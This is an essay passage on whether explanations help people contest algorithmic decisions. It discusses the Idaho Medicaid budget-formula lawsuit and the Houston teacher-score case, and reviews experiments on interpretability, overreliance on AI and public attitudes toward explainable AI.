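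Nobody could have found the formula's worst faults by reading it. According to the court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016), the state started with 3,512 records of past participants, threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong and finally used 733. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants, but the state had never checked how many people were affected.

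Much of this came out because the participants' lawyers questioned the state's staff under oath. The court awarded the lawyers about $400,000 for four years' work and described their investigation of the formula as crucial. The court held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. A year later, the Houston court was much more tolerant of a crude method.

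The state once had a simple procedure for staff to reconsider the program's figure. Staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, and the state then abolished the procedure. The appeals that remained were much harder to win. A manager would raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and refusals came without reasons.

Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, because the publisher objected to copying. Assessors transferred marks by hand from the booklet to three worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The court saw no way for participants to prove an error in the booklet without producing it.

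Many participants could not have appealed without help, however much the state disclosed. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. The court ordered the state to write down its standards, give reasons, let people use the relevant parts of the booklet, and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. The state now says it will pay and train such helpers (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *About the KW Lawsuit*), who resemble the free experts Vredenburgh thinks people should have.

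Participants won the case but still do not have a fair formula. The state promised a new one in a settlement but chose an assessment whose publisher kept the user's manual secret. In 2023 a judge ruled that the state must either disclose the manual to people who ask for it in budget appeals or find another supplier, as Lutz (2023) reports in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the state had to start again. In a *Memorandum Decision & Order* of March 2025, the court held the state in contempt for missing its deadline by almost three years. The lawsuit has still protected people's care, because the settlement lets them keep an earlier, higher budget while they wait.

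### Who can find which error

Someone with a personal explanation and someone with the code will tend to find different errors.

| Error | Who could find it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor misjudges what a person can do (Idaho) | The person or their family, with help | The scored pages and the reason for any change |
| The wrong pupils are linked to a teacher (Houston) | The teacher | The list of pupils, which the district provided |
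| A mistake in other teachers' data changes a score (Houston) | An expert | The code and everybody's data |
| The program refuses people whom the law includes (Spain) | A watchdog such as Civio | The law, with the code or test cases |
| Most records behind a formula are unusable (Idaho) | An expert in a lawsuit | The data and the staff's testimony |

People affected by a decision can spot a wrong entry about themselves without understanding the formula, as the bank's applicant could with the debts, but correcting that entry fixes only their own file. An expert who finds a fault in the rule may get the rule corrected for thousands of people, most of whom never knew about the fault. To find it, the expert needs far more information than a court would expect an individual to read.

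Experts also depend to some extent on individuals. The Idaho lawyers would have had no case if participants had not noticed the cuts and complained. People receiving their first budget would have had nothing to compare it with and might not have suspected a problem.

### Experiments on noticing mistakes

People who go to court usually have help from a union, a charity or a lawyer, so we can learn little from these cases about what explanations do for everyone else. Experiments can compare people who receive an explanation with people who don't. The best-known ones date from 2021 to 2023, and their results suggest that making a model readable doesn't make its mistakes obvious.

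*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight. Some people could see how it worked, while others saw only its price estimate.

People who could see how the two-input model worked were better at predicting what price it would give, but they did not follow its advice more closely than others did. Seeing how a model worked also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded people, so they paid less attention to the unusual apartment.

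This is strong evidence against assuming that a visible formula helps people catch errors, but it applies better to a loan officer than to an applicant, because the participants were judging apartments they knew nothing about. An applicant reading their own file has better information than the model's inputs, at least about their own debts.

Professionals can also miss a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. When the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Other clinicians saw the same predictions with images marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. Their accuracy fell by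 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Explanations help people more when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, they had little reason to use it. The Houston teachers had a similar problem, because the district's guides described the method but gave no one a way to verify a score.

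In another experiment, 267 participants imagined applying for a loan. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that an explanation made people feel better informed, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both results concern people's perceptions, which a bank could improve without correcting any errors.

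None of these four studies followed people through a real appeal, so the central claim remains untested. A direct test would start with refusals that the researchers know to be wrong. One group of applicants would receive only the score, a second the main reasons, a third the reasons and the figures on file, and a fourth the reasons, the figures and an adviser. The researchers would then count how many errors each group got corrected and how many correct refusals it disputed. The test could also include a group whose cases staff simply review again, because in Idaho reconsideration raised most of the budgets it covered without requiring participants to understand the formula.

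### What the public says it wants

People value explanations for reasons other than winning appeals. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 people about AI in seven studies. People wanted AI systems to be interpretable across a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritised accuracy, most strongly in those same situations.

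These findings give some support to Coglianese and Lehr, who would let an agency use an inscrutable system that makes fewer mistakes, but the support is weaker than it looks. The researchers told people that they had to choose between accuracy and explanation, whereas Rudin's work on credit and criminal records suggests that an agency often doesn't have to. The respondents were also judging systems in general, before any of those systems had refused them something. The studies came out shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so public opinion may have changed since.
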